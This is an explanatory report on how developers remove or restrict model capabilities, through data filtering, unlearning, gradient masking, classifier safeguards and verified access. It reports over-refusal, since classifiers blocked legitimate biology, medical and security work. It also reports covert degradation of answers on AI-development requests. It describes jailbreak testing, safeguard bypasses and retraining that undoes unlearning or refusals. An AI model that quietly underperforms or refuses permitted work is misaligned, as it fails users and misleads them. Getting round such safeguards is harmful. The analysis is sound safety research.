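Developers can try to remove a function before, during or after training. To judge the result, researchers measure how badly the model does on the target subject, how well it still does on everything else, and how much further training it takes to bring the ability back. Most experiments remove something harmless, such as general medicine, Korean or a programming language, because few researchers can afford to train a model large enough to have a dangerous ability.

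### Leaving out the training data

The most direct method is to keep text about a subject out of the training data. Training sets contain hundreds of millions of documents, so software has to sort them.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this with biology that could help someone make a weapon, filtering the training data in two stages. The first stage flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list, which let more than 90% of the data through with almost no computation. In the second, a small classifier read the flagged documents and rejected those that were really about the target subject. The classifier used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model.

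In one study, researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on filtered data and some on unfiltered data. For the main phase of training, they filtered with a word list alone, which removed 8.42% of the documents. The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder of two tests of the knowledge the researchers meant to filter out. They matched the unfiltered model on general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension.

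The models' ignorance also largely survived further training on about 300 million tokens of text on the subject, over ten times more than safeguards added after training could withstand. O'Brien and colleagues warn that this amount of training is still not very much for a determined group with computers and expertise, although they think good training material would be hard to collect. The models were also weak for their size and were never turned into chatbots.

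Filters discard a lot of harmless text. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, point out that only 44% of what the *Deep Ignorance* classifier flagged was hazardous biology. Much of the harmless text is lost because filters reject a whole document over a few sentences. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore kept the documents and stopped the model from learning from particular words and phrases in them.

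The researchers tried to remove medical ability, so this is the closest experiment to removing the function that the patient with chest pain wants. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest filtered models scored near chance on questions from Indian medical entrance exams and on questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. These models lost a little ability in biology and none in other sciences or the humanities. Filtering worked better on larger models. At 1.8 billion parameters, the filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. When the researchers rejected whole documents instead, the equivalent compute fell by a factor of only about 30.

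Removing medical knowledge didn't stop the models from answering medical questions. One answered a question about dry lips by listing cancer and heart disease as possible causes. A company that removed a chatbot's ability to diagnose and did nothing else could leave patients worse off, because the chatbot could still answer their questions without the medical knowledge it needs.

Rathi and Radford trained the filtered models to refuse medical questions, and the best of them refused about twice as often as an unfiltered model with the same training. But the filtered models had trouble telling neurology from infectious disease. A company could therefore teach such a model to refuse all medical questions, but would struggle to make it answer questions about flu while refusing those about strokes.

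Some developers already filter training data to keep harmful abilities out of their models. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic removed information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data of experimental models. Accuracy on a test of harmful abilities fell by 33% relative to the random-guessing baseline, and the models kept their useful abilities. OpenAI filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge out of the data for gpt-oss, whose weights anyone can download. Developers of biological models also filter their data. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), EvolutionaryScale left a large set of viral proteins out of the training data for the open version of ESM3, and the developers of Evo 2, a model trained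 on genomes, excluded viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms.

Outsiders can't easily judge how well filtering the training data worked in the released models. O'Brien and colleagues reported in 2025 that none of the leading developers that mentioned filtering had given precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they checked the result. To measure the effect, an outsider would need an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data, and companies have little reason to train and publish one.

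Filtering also adds expense because every combination of abilities needs its own training run, and it gives whoever runs the filter a good deal of power. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) argues that the technique that suppresses weapons knowledge would suppress unwelcome information just as well. Someone who filters a public dataset could even shape models that other developers train on it, without those developers knowing.

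### Unlearning after training

Unlearning uses far fewer resources because it starts from a finished model. The developer collects examples of what the model should forget and what it should keep, then trains it further toward both goals. One popular method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), pushes the model's internal activity in a random direction on the first set of examples and holds it steady on the second. Other methods make the model's predictions on the first set as uncertain as possible. The developer may need to label less than 0.01% of the original training data.

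RMU's designers released it in 2024 along with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), a set of multiple-choice questions on subjects such as biology and cybersecurity. The questions are harmless, but a model that can answer them probably also has dangerous knowledge. WMDP, whose datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, became the standard way to measure unlearning.

WMDP is a flawed measure. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on its biology questions, while random guessing would score 25%. They discarded every question that three other models had answered correctly from the options alone, without seeing the question. WMDP also tests what a model knows, which is very different from being able to carry out laboratory work.

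The larger problem is that unlearning doesn't last. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, the largest model treated with RMU initially showed less medical knowledge than their best filtered model, but it regained that knowledge with one-thirteenth of the further training the filtered model needed. O'Brien and colleagues found that even further training on harmless encyclopedia articles quickly undid a related method called circuit breaking. A business that trained such a model on its own documents might accidentally restore the ability.

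In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), Lee, Foote and colleagues trained one model with 100 million parameters on English and Korean, and an identical one on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs in both languages, until the two behaved almost identically. When both models were then trained on Korean text, the formerly bilingual model relearned Korean much faster than the other learned it, because its weights had kept knowledge that its outputs no longer showed.

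Under a rule that requires a developer to remove a function, a regulator who tested the two models by asking questions would pass both. To tell them apart, the regulator would need either records of how the developer trained each model or a test of how quickly each one relearns the function.

### Distilling an unlearned model into a fresh one

Lee and colleagues found a way to make unlearning last. They apply an ordinary unlearning method to a model, then distil that model into a new network, which starts with random weights and learns to imitate the model's outputs. The suppressed ability doesn't appear in those outputs, so the new network doesn't learn it. In some of the experiments, the new network relearned the removed ability almost as slowly as a model that had never seen the material.

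Training a network from nothing is expensive, so they also tried a compromise in which the developer damages the unlearned model and then repairs it:

damaged weights = (1 − *α*) × unlearned weights + *α* × *β* × random noise

Here *α* sets how much of the old model is kept, and *β* sets the strength of the noise, which made less difference. At *α* = 0 nothing changes, and when *α* and *β* are both 1 the network is entirely new. The developer then trains the damaged copy to imitate the unlearned model until it works again. More damage made the removal more durable but increased the compute needed for the repair. At the strongest setting, the removal was as durable as with perfect filtering and took 60% to 80% of the compute of retraining from scratch.

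Side effects were worse when Lee and colleagues applied the method to a real model, Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma-2-2B, using the WMDP questions on biology and cybersecurity. The removed knowledge became harder to relearn, but scores on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, fell by 4.88%. They attribute the drop to a repair stage that used only 0.015% as much data as the original training. They expect a developer with more compute to do better, which is plausible but untested. Many companies already distil large models into smaller, cheaper ones, and unlearning first would add little to their costs.

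### Confining knowledge to a removable part

Another approach, introduced in *Gradient Routing* (2024), lets the model learn the subject but controls where in the model that knowledge is stored. During training, software calculates how every weight should change to improve the model's predictions on each piece of text. These suggested changes are called gradients, and a developer can block some of them.

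Shilov and colleagues, working with Anthropic, refined this into selective gradient masking. They tested it by removing biology from a model with 254 million parameters that they trained on English Wikipedia:

1. They reserved a small part of each layer of the network for biology, about 3% of one type of component and under 2% of another.
2. When the model read an article labelled as biology, they let only the reserved weights change.
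3. When it read some of the other articles, they switched the reserved weights off, so that the rest of the network learned to manage without them.
4. On all the remaining text, they trained the whole network normally.
5. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero.

They compared the result with two filtered models. One was trained without biology articles, and the other also without articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. For any given level of general knowledge, the masked model had less knowledge of biology than either. Its general performance was about what an ordinary model would reach with 5% less compute. It kept more knowledge of the neighbouring subjects than the strictly filtered model, but less than the model filtered only for biology.

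Removal by masking was also about as durable as filtering:

| Method | Further biology text before the model matched an ordinary one |
|---|---|
| Unlearning with RMU | 13 million tokens |
| Filtering out biology articles | 85 million tokens |
| Filtering out biology and neighbouring subjects | 92 million tokens |
| Selective gradient masking | 92 million tokens |

Masking is less affected by labelling mistakes than filtering is. Once the model starts storing a subject in the reserved weights, unlabelled text on that subject mostly changes those weights too. Shilov and colleagues measured this in a smaller model trained on English and Spanish stories. They left 144 million tokens of Spanish unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on fewer than one million Spanish tokens.

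In the largest test so far, *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (July 2026), Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues added a small separate module to the network for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Text on a subject always trained that subject's module but only sometimes trained the shared network. A developer can switch each module on or off, so one training run gives 16 combinations.

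In a model with 800 million parameters, switching modules off came close to matching separately filtered models, and producing the five versions compared took a fifth of the training compute. When only half the data had labels, switching modules off worked much better than filtering. On the removed subjects, the model performed like an ordinary one that had completed 60% of its training, compared with 85% for a filtered model. It still had a good deal of ability on those subjects, though at this size much of that may be a general grasp of language. As models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, their performance on the removed subjects fell steadily relative to an ordinary model's.

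This design would appeal to the company that runs the programmer's coding assistant, which could sell one model and switch on the cybersecurity module only for customers it had checked. But Roland and colleagues measured how well the models predict text, not what they can do for a user. They also don't know whether the separation would survive the later training that turns a model into a chatbot, or whether the trend continues in models as large as the best commercial ones. Developers may also not want the added complexity. *DETER* (2026) describes a simpler variant that reserves no weights and instead suppresses the subject at intervals throughout training.

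### Knowledge that arrives from outside

A model with no stored knowledge of a subject can still use information about it supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the summaries of biology papers and asked each with and without its summary. When given the summary, both the filtered models and the unfiltered one did well. Shilov and colleagues expect masking to have the same limitation.

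A search tool can supply the missing information as easily as a user can, and most chatbots now have one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that this limits what any change to training can guarantee. The limit is less serious when the dangerous information is already on the web, because the person could have found it without the model. It is more serious if the model can combine scattered papers into a plan that the person couldn't have made alone.

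O'Brien and colleagues found that circuit breaking, though fragile, covers some of this gap because it interferes with the model's use of the subject even when the text is in the prompt. Combining it with filtering gave the best protection overall, although no combination held against every attack they tried. They also suggest that a company that keeps its weights private could run a model that knows nothing about a sensitive field and connect it to a specialist library only for trusted users, which would make access easier to control.

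### Facts and skills

All these methods require identifying the data that teaches an ability. That is feasible for virology, which has its own vocabulary and journals and makes up a fairly small share of the world's text. It is much harder for broad skills and dispositions.

Other researchers found that filtering out toxic language sometimes left models easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model can insult someone without having read many insults, because doing so takes no precise knowledge, and that it may need some familiarity with bad behaviour to resist it. Scientific facts, by contrast, are precise, and a model learns them from a small subset of documents. This is a hypothesis, but it fits the results so far.

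Skills such as arithmetic can sometimes be removed. In another experiment, Lee and colleagues removed multiplication and division from a small model while keeping addition and subtraction. But they had generated the arithmetic problems themselves and knew exactly which examples taught each operation. Even then, one method left the model 80% accurate at addition and subtraction, while RMU left it only 62% accurate.

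Diagnosis depends partly on factual knowledge, and a developer can remove much of that knowledge from a model, as Rathi and Radford did. The model would still be able to reason from symptoms to causes, because that is a general skill, and it could use that skill if given a medical textbook.

Coding as a whole is harder to remove than Lisp, which Roland and colleagues could remove because it has a distinctive notation and little else in the training data depends on it. Their cybersecurity module learned from academic papers, so switching it off removes knowledge of the field, but the shared network still learns from ordinary code how programs work and fail. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as unsolved whether dangerous abilities can emerge from harmless data that a filter has approved.

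Anthropic has tried to limit hacking ability in some of its general models. ITPro reported that the company said it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the cyber capabilities of Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026, during training. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, Mowshowitz summarised the model's hacking ability as similar to that of its predecessor, Opus 4.6, although the new model was more capable overall. This is consistent with a partly successful effort, but people outside Anthropic can't tell how much the effort achieved because the company released no version trained without it.

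Anthropic avoided training Claude Opus 5, released in July, on any cyber tasks. In a passage that Willison quotes, the company says the model still improved substantially at them because it had become more capable in general. It came close to Mythos 5 at finding vulnerabilities but remained well behind at exploiting them. The choice of training tasks therefore seems to have slowed progress at exploitation, the more dangerous skill, without preventing the model from learning to find vulnerabilities, which programmers also need to do. Avoiding these tasks is a milder step than filtering out every text about security, so Opus 5 doesn't show what a thorough filter would do. Such a filter would probably also make the model worse at writing secure code.

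Persuasion has no boundary of this kind. Sermons, adverts, court judgments, newspaper columns and letters asking for a loan all teach it, and a model trained on none of them would be of little use to anyone. A developer could still avoid making a model more persuasive by not using the kind of post-training that raised persuasiveness in the British experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. Even then, the model would be persuasive, because it can change minds simply by supplying facts and evidence.

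## Can one function be restricted while the model stays whole?

If a developer can't remove a model's hacking ability without harming its programming ability, the developer can leave the skill in the weights and control who can use it. The model stays on the company's own computers, and software around it filters requests. The clearest case is Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which the June 2026 export order briefly stopped. Both products run on the same underlying model under different restrictions.

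### How the controls work

Refusal training teaches the model itself to decline dangerous requests. This changes the weights, so it affects everyone who uses them. Whether the model refuses also depends on its judgment of the person asking. A user can claim to have permission to attack a network, and the model usually can't check. Before releasing Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found that it accepted such claims somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5, another of its models.

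A safeguard classifier screens the conversation from outside the model. Nachez's *Same model, different safeguards* describes this protection as a layer the company applies when the model runs, separate from the weights. Anthropic can therefore retrain a classifier without changing the model, or give different customers different classifiers.

When a classifier flags a request, the company can refuse it or send it to a weaker model. Sending it to a weaker model is better for people flagged by mistake, because they still get an answer. It also protects less, because it withholds only what the stronger model can do beyond the weaker one, so the weaker model needs its own safeguards.

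With verified access, the company relaxes some of these controls for customers whose identity and purpose it has checked.

### One model, two products

The launch announcement, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), names three areas in which Claude Opus 4.8, then the company's next most capable model, would answer in place of Fable 5:

- **Cybersecurity**, including writing attacks that exploit a weakness and the other steps of a break-in, such as scouting a network and moving through it.
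- **Biology and chemistry**, where Anthropic redirected most requests of any kind.
- **Distillation** of Fable 5 into rival models.

Early data showed no redirection in more than 95% of sessions, and users got a notice when it happened.

Anthropic made the biology restriction so wide because it no longer trusted a narrow block on weapons questions. In one test, the company's strongest models predicted how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. Gene therapies use this type of virus to deliver their contents. The models beat specialised protein models at the task, although Anthropic hadn't trained them for it. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

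Anthropic also limited a fourth area, the development of advanced AI models, at first secretly. Fable 5 would still respond helpfully, but Anthropic reduced its effectiveness by altering the prompt or the model's internal activity, or by using a small set of extra trained parameters. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, according to a passage quoted in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Mowshowitz). *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that researchers and developers accused the company of "secret sabotage". Anthropic then began redirecting these requests visibly. The secret version was worse for users because a programmer who got a poor answer couldn't tell whether to blame the model, his question or the company.

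Anthropic gave security partners access to Mythos 5 with the cyber safeguards lifted. It planned separate access for biologists, with the biology and chemistry safeguards lifted and the cyber safeguards still in place. Anthropic can therefore relax safeguards in one area without relaxing them in the other or changing the model's weights. The same arrangement continues in version 5.2, released in November, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) again describes one underlying model.

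The table shows which model should answer each of five requests under the rules Anthropic has described for versions 5.1 and 5.2, if the classifiers make no mistakes. "Full model" means Fable or Mythos.

| Request | Ordinary user | Verified security team | Verified life scientist |
|---|---|---|---|
| What could be making my chest feel tight? | Full model | Full model | Full model |
| Find the weakness in this login page's source code | Full model | Full model | Full model |
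| Write a working attack on that weakness | Opus 4.8 | Full model, if the team's access tier allows it | Opus 4.8 |
| Design a protein for a new drug | Opus 5 | Opus 5 | Full model |
| Write a dozen versions of this campaign text | Full model | Full model | Full model |

Persuasion isn't among the redirected areas, so the campaigner gets the full model whatever he plans to do with the texts.

### How well the safeguards held

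Before the launch, Anthropic paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a technique that would let a user work as if the safeguards weren't there. They found none in more than 1,000 hours of bug bounty testing, although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short session. Another partner tried harmful single requests about planning attacks, writing exploits and evading defences, and Fable 5 complied with none of them, with or without 30 publicly known jailbreaks.

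These results are strong, but Anthropic commissioned the tests and chose what to publish. The company thinks it is probably impossible to rule out universal jailbreaks. It aims to make them slow and difficult enough that it can catch users before they do large-scale damage.

Part of the protection comes from deliberately blocking some requests that Anthropic knows are probably harmless. Anthropic calls this zone a safety margin. Someone who gets a request just past the classifiers then reaches only the margin, not the dangerous material beyond it. Anthropic thinks the bypass Amazon's researchers found in June reached only the margin. Fable 5's margin was much larger than that of any earlier model.

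### What the other functions lost

That margin hindered people who worked near the restricted areas. A tester who uses the name seconds0 put 120 multiple-choice exam questions to Fable 5 at launch, and the classifier blocked 43 of them. It blocked all 15 on high-school biology and 11 of the 15 on virology, but none on mathematics, philosophy or econometrics. Opus 4.8 answered all 120. The tester deliberately included many questions close to the restricted subjects, so the 36% block rate is a poor guide to ordinary use. The clustering of mistakes in biology, chemistry and medicine is more informative.

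Security workers had similar trouble. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told CSO that Fable 5 had passed his routine work on incident response and forensics to Opus 4.8. Anthropic says it wants to support this kind of defensive work.

Anthropic blocked almost all biology at launch so that it could release Fable 5 for everything else. It estimates that waiting for a precise classifier would have taken weeks or months. It then rewrote the rules that define what the classifier should catch, asked experts inside and outside the company to comment, and retrained the classifier on new examples. In August it loosened the classifier, though it was no less worried about biological weapons. Redirections fell by about 85% in its tests, according to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

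In June, Opus 4.8 would probably have answered the patient with tightness in her chest. Since August she should get Fable, because Anthropic lists understanding symptoms and interpreting lab results among the questions that now reach it. The first classifier covered both biology and the closely related field of medicine, so she lost the better model even though nobody suspected her of making a weapon.

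Professional biologists gained much less, because requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional research or drug development. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) also describes users whose sessions had stopped partway through harmless tasks.

#### The gap on a coding test

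Because Fable and Mythos share their weights, the difference between their scores on a test measures how much the safeguards lower performance. Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests an AI agent's ability to do long technical tasks on a computer, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*.

Anthropic's explanation is that an earlier, less precise version of the cyber safeguards was triggered on some tasks, which Opus 4.8 then completed. The blogger paddo (2026) points out in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that the 66 tasks cover subjects such as physics simulation, computer-aided design and formal proofs, not cybersecurity. So a restriction on one function made the product worse at others.

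The gap is three or four tasks out of 66. Each score has a standard error of about two points, so the true gap could be close to zero or as high as ten points. Fable 5.1 went on sale with improved safeguards, which Anthropic expects to interrupt coding sessions about 60% less often than the old ones. It also lets everyone search source code for vulnerabilities, so the programmer can now ask where his login page is weak, but it still redirects requests to write exploits, test a network by attacking it or scan compiled programs.

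Version 5.2 has a smaller gap on a different test. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3% on Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of scientific tasks. Because the tests differ, the two gaps don't show how much the safeguards improved between versions.

Redirection also creates work for companies that build on these models. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* explains that flagged cyber requests go to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests to Opus 5, and that developers who use its API have to set up the redirection themselves. A company that built a diagnostic device on Fable 5.2 might have to test two models, because either could answer a patient. But the company could use its own classifier to keep the device to its stated purpose, as the FDA's proposed benchmark on scope would require.

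### Why most blocked requests are harmless

When harmful requests are rare, most of the requests that even a very accurate classifier blocks are harmless. In an invented example, a company receives 10 million requests, of which 100 are harmful. Its classifier catches 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the harmless ones, so it blocks 99 harmful requests and about 50,000 harmless ones.

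| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 100 | 9,999,900 | 10,000,000 |
| Blocked | 99 | 50,000 | 50,099 |
| Let through | 1 | 9,949,900 | 9,949,901 |

Only 99 of the 50,099 blocked requests (0.2%) are harmful, so about 505 legitimate requests are blocked for every harmful one.

Better detection would hardly change this, because there is only one more harmful request to catch. Cutting false alarms by 85%, as Anthropic reported doing for biology, would help more, but the 7,500 requests still wrongly blocked would make up 98.7% of everything blocked.

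Small error rates also add up over a long session. If false alarms occur at random at a rate of 0.5%, the chance of at least one in *n* harmless requests is 1 − 0.995ⁿ. That is 5% for a chat of ten requests and 63% for a coding agent that sends 200. In practice the alarms cluster, so most users never see one and a biologist sees many. By the same formula, if a law required a separate classifier for each of ten functions, and each had a false alarm rate of 0.5%, about 5% of harmless requests would trigger at least one.

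Giving 505 people a slightly weaker answer is worthwhile if it stops someone who is making a biological weapon, but not if it stops one spam email. Because the answer depends on the harm, there is good reason to reserve automatic blocking for the most dangerous functions and use other controls elsewhere.

Companies rarely publish error rates from real use. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives some for a tool that prompts Claude, after each reply, to assess the conversation so far. On Fable 5, the tool flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier rated as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false alarm rate of 1%. If the invented figures above counted conversations instead of requests, a tool with these rates would produce 78 correct flags and about 100,000 false ones.

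So many false flags are acceptable because they don't affect users. The tool gives each conversation a priority score so that human reviewers can start with the worst, and since June it has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods missed. The 78% comes from a comparison with another classifier, so it leaves out any harmful conversation that both overlooked.

### Deciding who is a legitimate user

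No classifier can distinguish a login page's owner from an intruder if both send the same request. Verified access supplies the missing information about the user from outside the conversation.

Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program, which it developed with the US government, relaxes the biology safeguards for professional research and leaves the others in place. Its Cyber Verification Program does the same for security work. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards* describes three tiers of access. According to that document, reviewing code, patching known problems and sorting security alerts don't require verification, but checking that an exploit works or attacking a client's network with permission may require it.

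According to Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude*, applicants describe their organisation, their security work and the person applying, and attest that they have the security controls their tier requires. An organisation applies once, and its administrators choose which staff get access. Independent researchers can apply only for the Defense Access tier.

OpenAI has a similar scheme for security work, Trusted Access for Cyber. It also seems to offer a separate model for this work, since Anthropic's comparison table for version 5.2 lists GPT-6 Cyber. That model scored 61% on a hacking test and Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3%, but the scores can't be compared fairly because each company used its own tasks. In biology, OpenAI has switched off its filters for at least one outside group, the evaluators at SecureBio.

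These schemes require a company to do work that governments usually do when they license doctors or explosives dealers. It has to verify that applicants are who they claim to be, do the work they describe, and won't let outsiders use their accounts. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* limits the relaxed safeguards to systems that a team is authorised to protect. Anthropic can read a team's description of its work but can't easily tell whether each network the team attacks belongs to a client. An employee of a respectable firm could also misuse a genuine account.

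The company therefore has to keep monitoring use after its checks. Anthropic made 30-day storage of all traffic a condition of using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, partly to catch attacks that spread across many requests. Storage partly solves the problem of a harmful task split into harmless-looking steps, since a reviewer can see the steps together. It also requires hospitals and banks to hand over conversations they would rather keep private. In response to complaints, Anthropic is building a system that stores the data in the customer's own cloud and, by default, leaves any human review to the customer. Until it is ready, eligible customers can use the models without storage.

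Some legitimate users will fail the checks or never get the chance to apply. When Mythos 5.1 came out in September, only a set of US organisations could use it, although Anthropic was working with the government to widen access at home and abroad. A volunteer who maintains widely used free software may find it harder to document her work than a large security firm would, though she could need access just as much.

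Anthropic also has a conflict of interest when it restricts requests about AI development, because some of the people making them are its rivals. It can judge biologists and network defenders fairly impartially because it doesn't compete with most of them. Mowshowitz describes the AI development restriction as Anthropic not wanting rivals to use the model for work relevant to training the most advanced models. Anthropic may also have sound safety reasons, but outsiders can't tell how much each motive counts. An independent body could decide who qualifies, or at least hear appeals.

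A company can avoid some of these judgements by selling a narrow product. Claude Security, which scans a customer's code for vulnerabilities and suggests repairs for a person to review, runs on Mythos 5.2. When it ran on Mythos 5.1, any business with an enterprise subscription could use it without being a verified security firm. Customers get the unrestricted model's results for this task but can't use the model for anything else. This is close to the single, clearly bounded function that the FDA's method rewards.

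### Models that anyone can download

All these controls depend on the company running the model. Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone with suitable computers can run the model without the classifiers or redirection, and the developer has no accounts to verify or stored traffic to review. When Anthropic improved its biology classifier in August, every user of Fable 5 got the new version at once. A developer that found a similar fault in a downloadable model could publish a correction, but it couldn't make anyone install it.

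Refusal training stays in the weights when a model is copied, but further training can undo it, much as it undid circuit breaking. Someone who stole the weights could also remove it this way, and distillation can have a similar effect. If a rival copied Fable 5's hacking skill into its own model and released that model without safeguards, Anthropic's classifiers would not restrict its use. Anthropic therefore redirects suspected distillation attempts as well as requests about hacking and biology.

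Open models also limit what restrictions on closed ones can achieve. Kimi K2.7 was one of the models that matched Fable 5 in Anthropic's review of the Amazon report, and its developer, the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has published the weights of earlier Kimi models. Blocking a request to Fable 5 does little good if the user can get the same help from a model on their own computer. Access controls are most useful for abilities that only a few closed models have, and they become less useful as open models catch up.

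A developer that wants to publish weights safely has to act before release, by filtering the training data or by publishing only a small version of the model.
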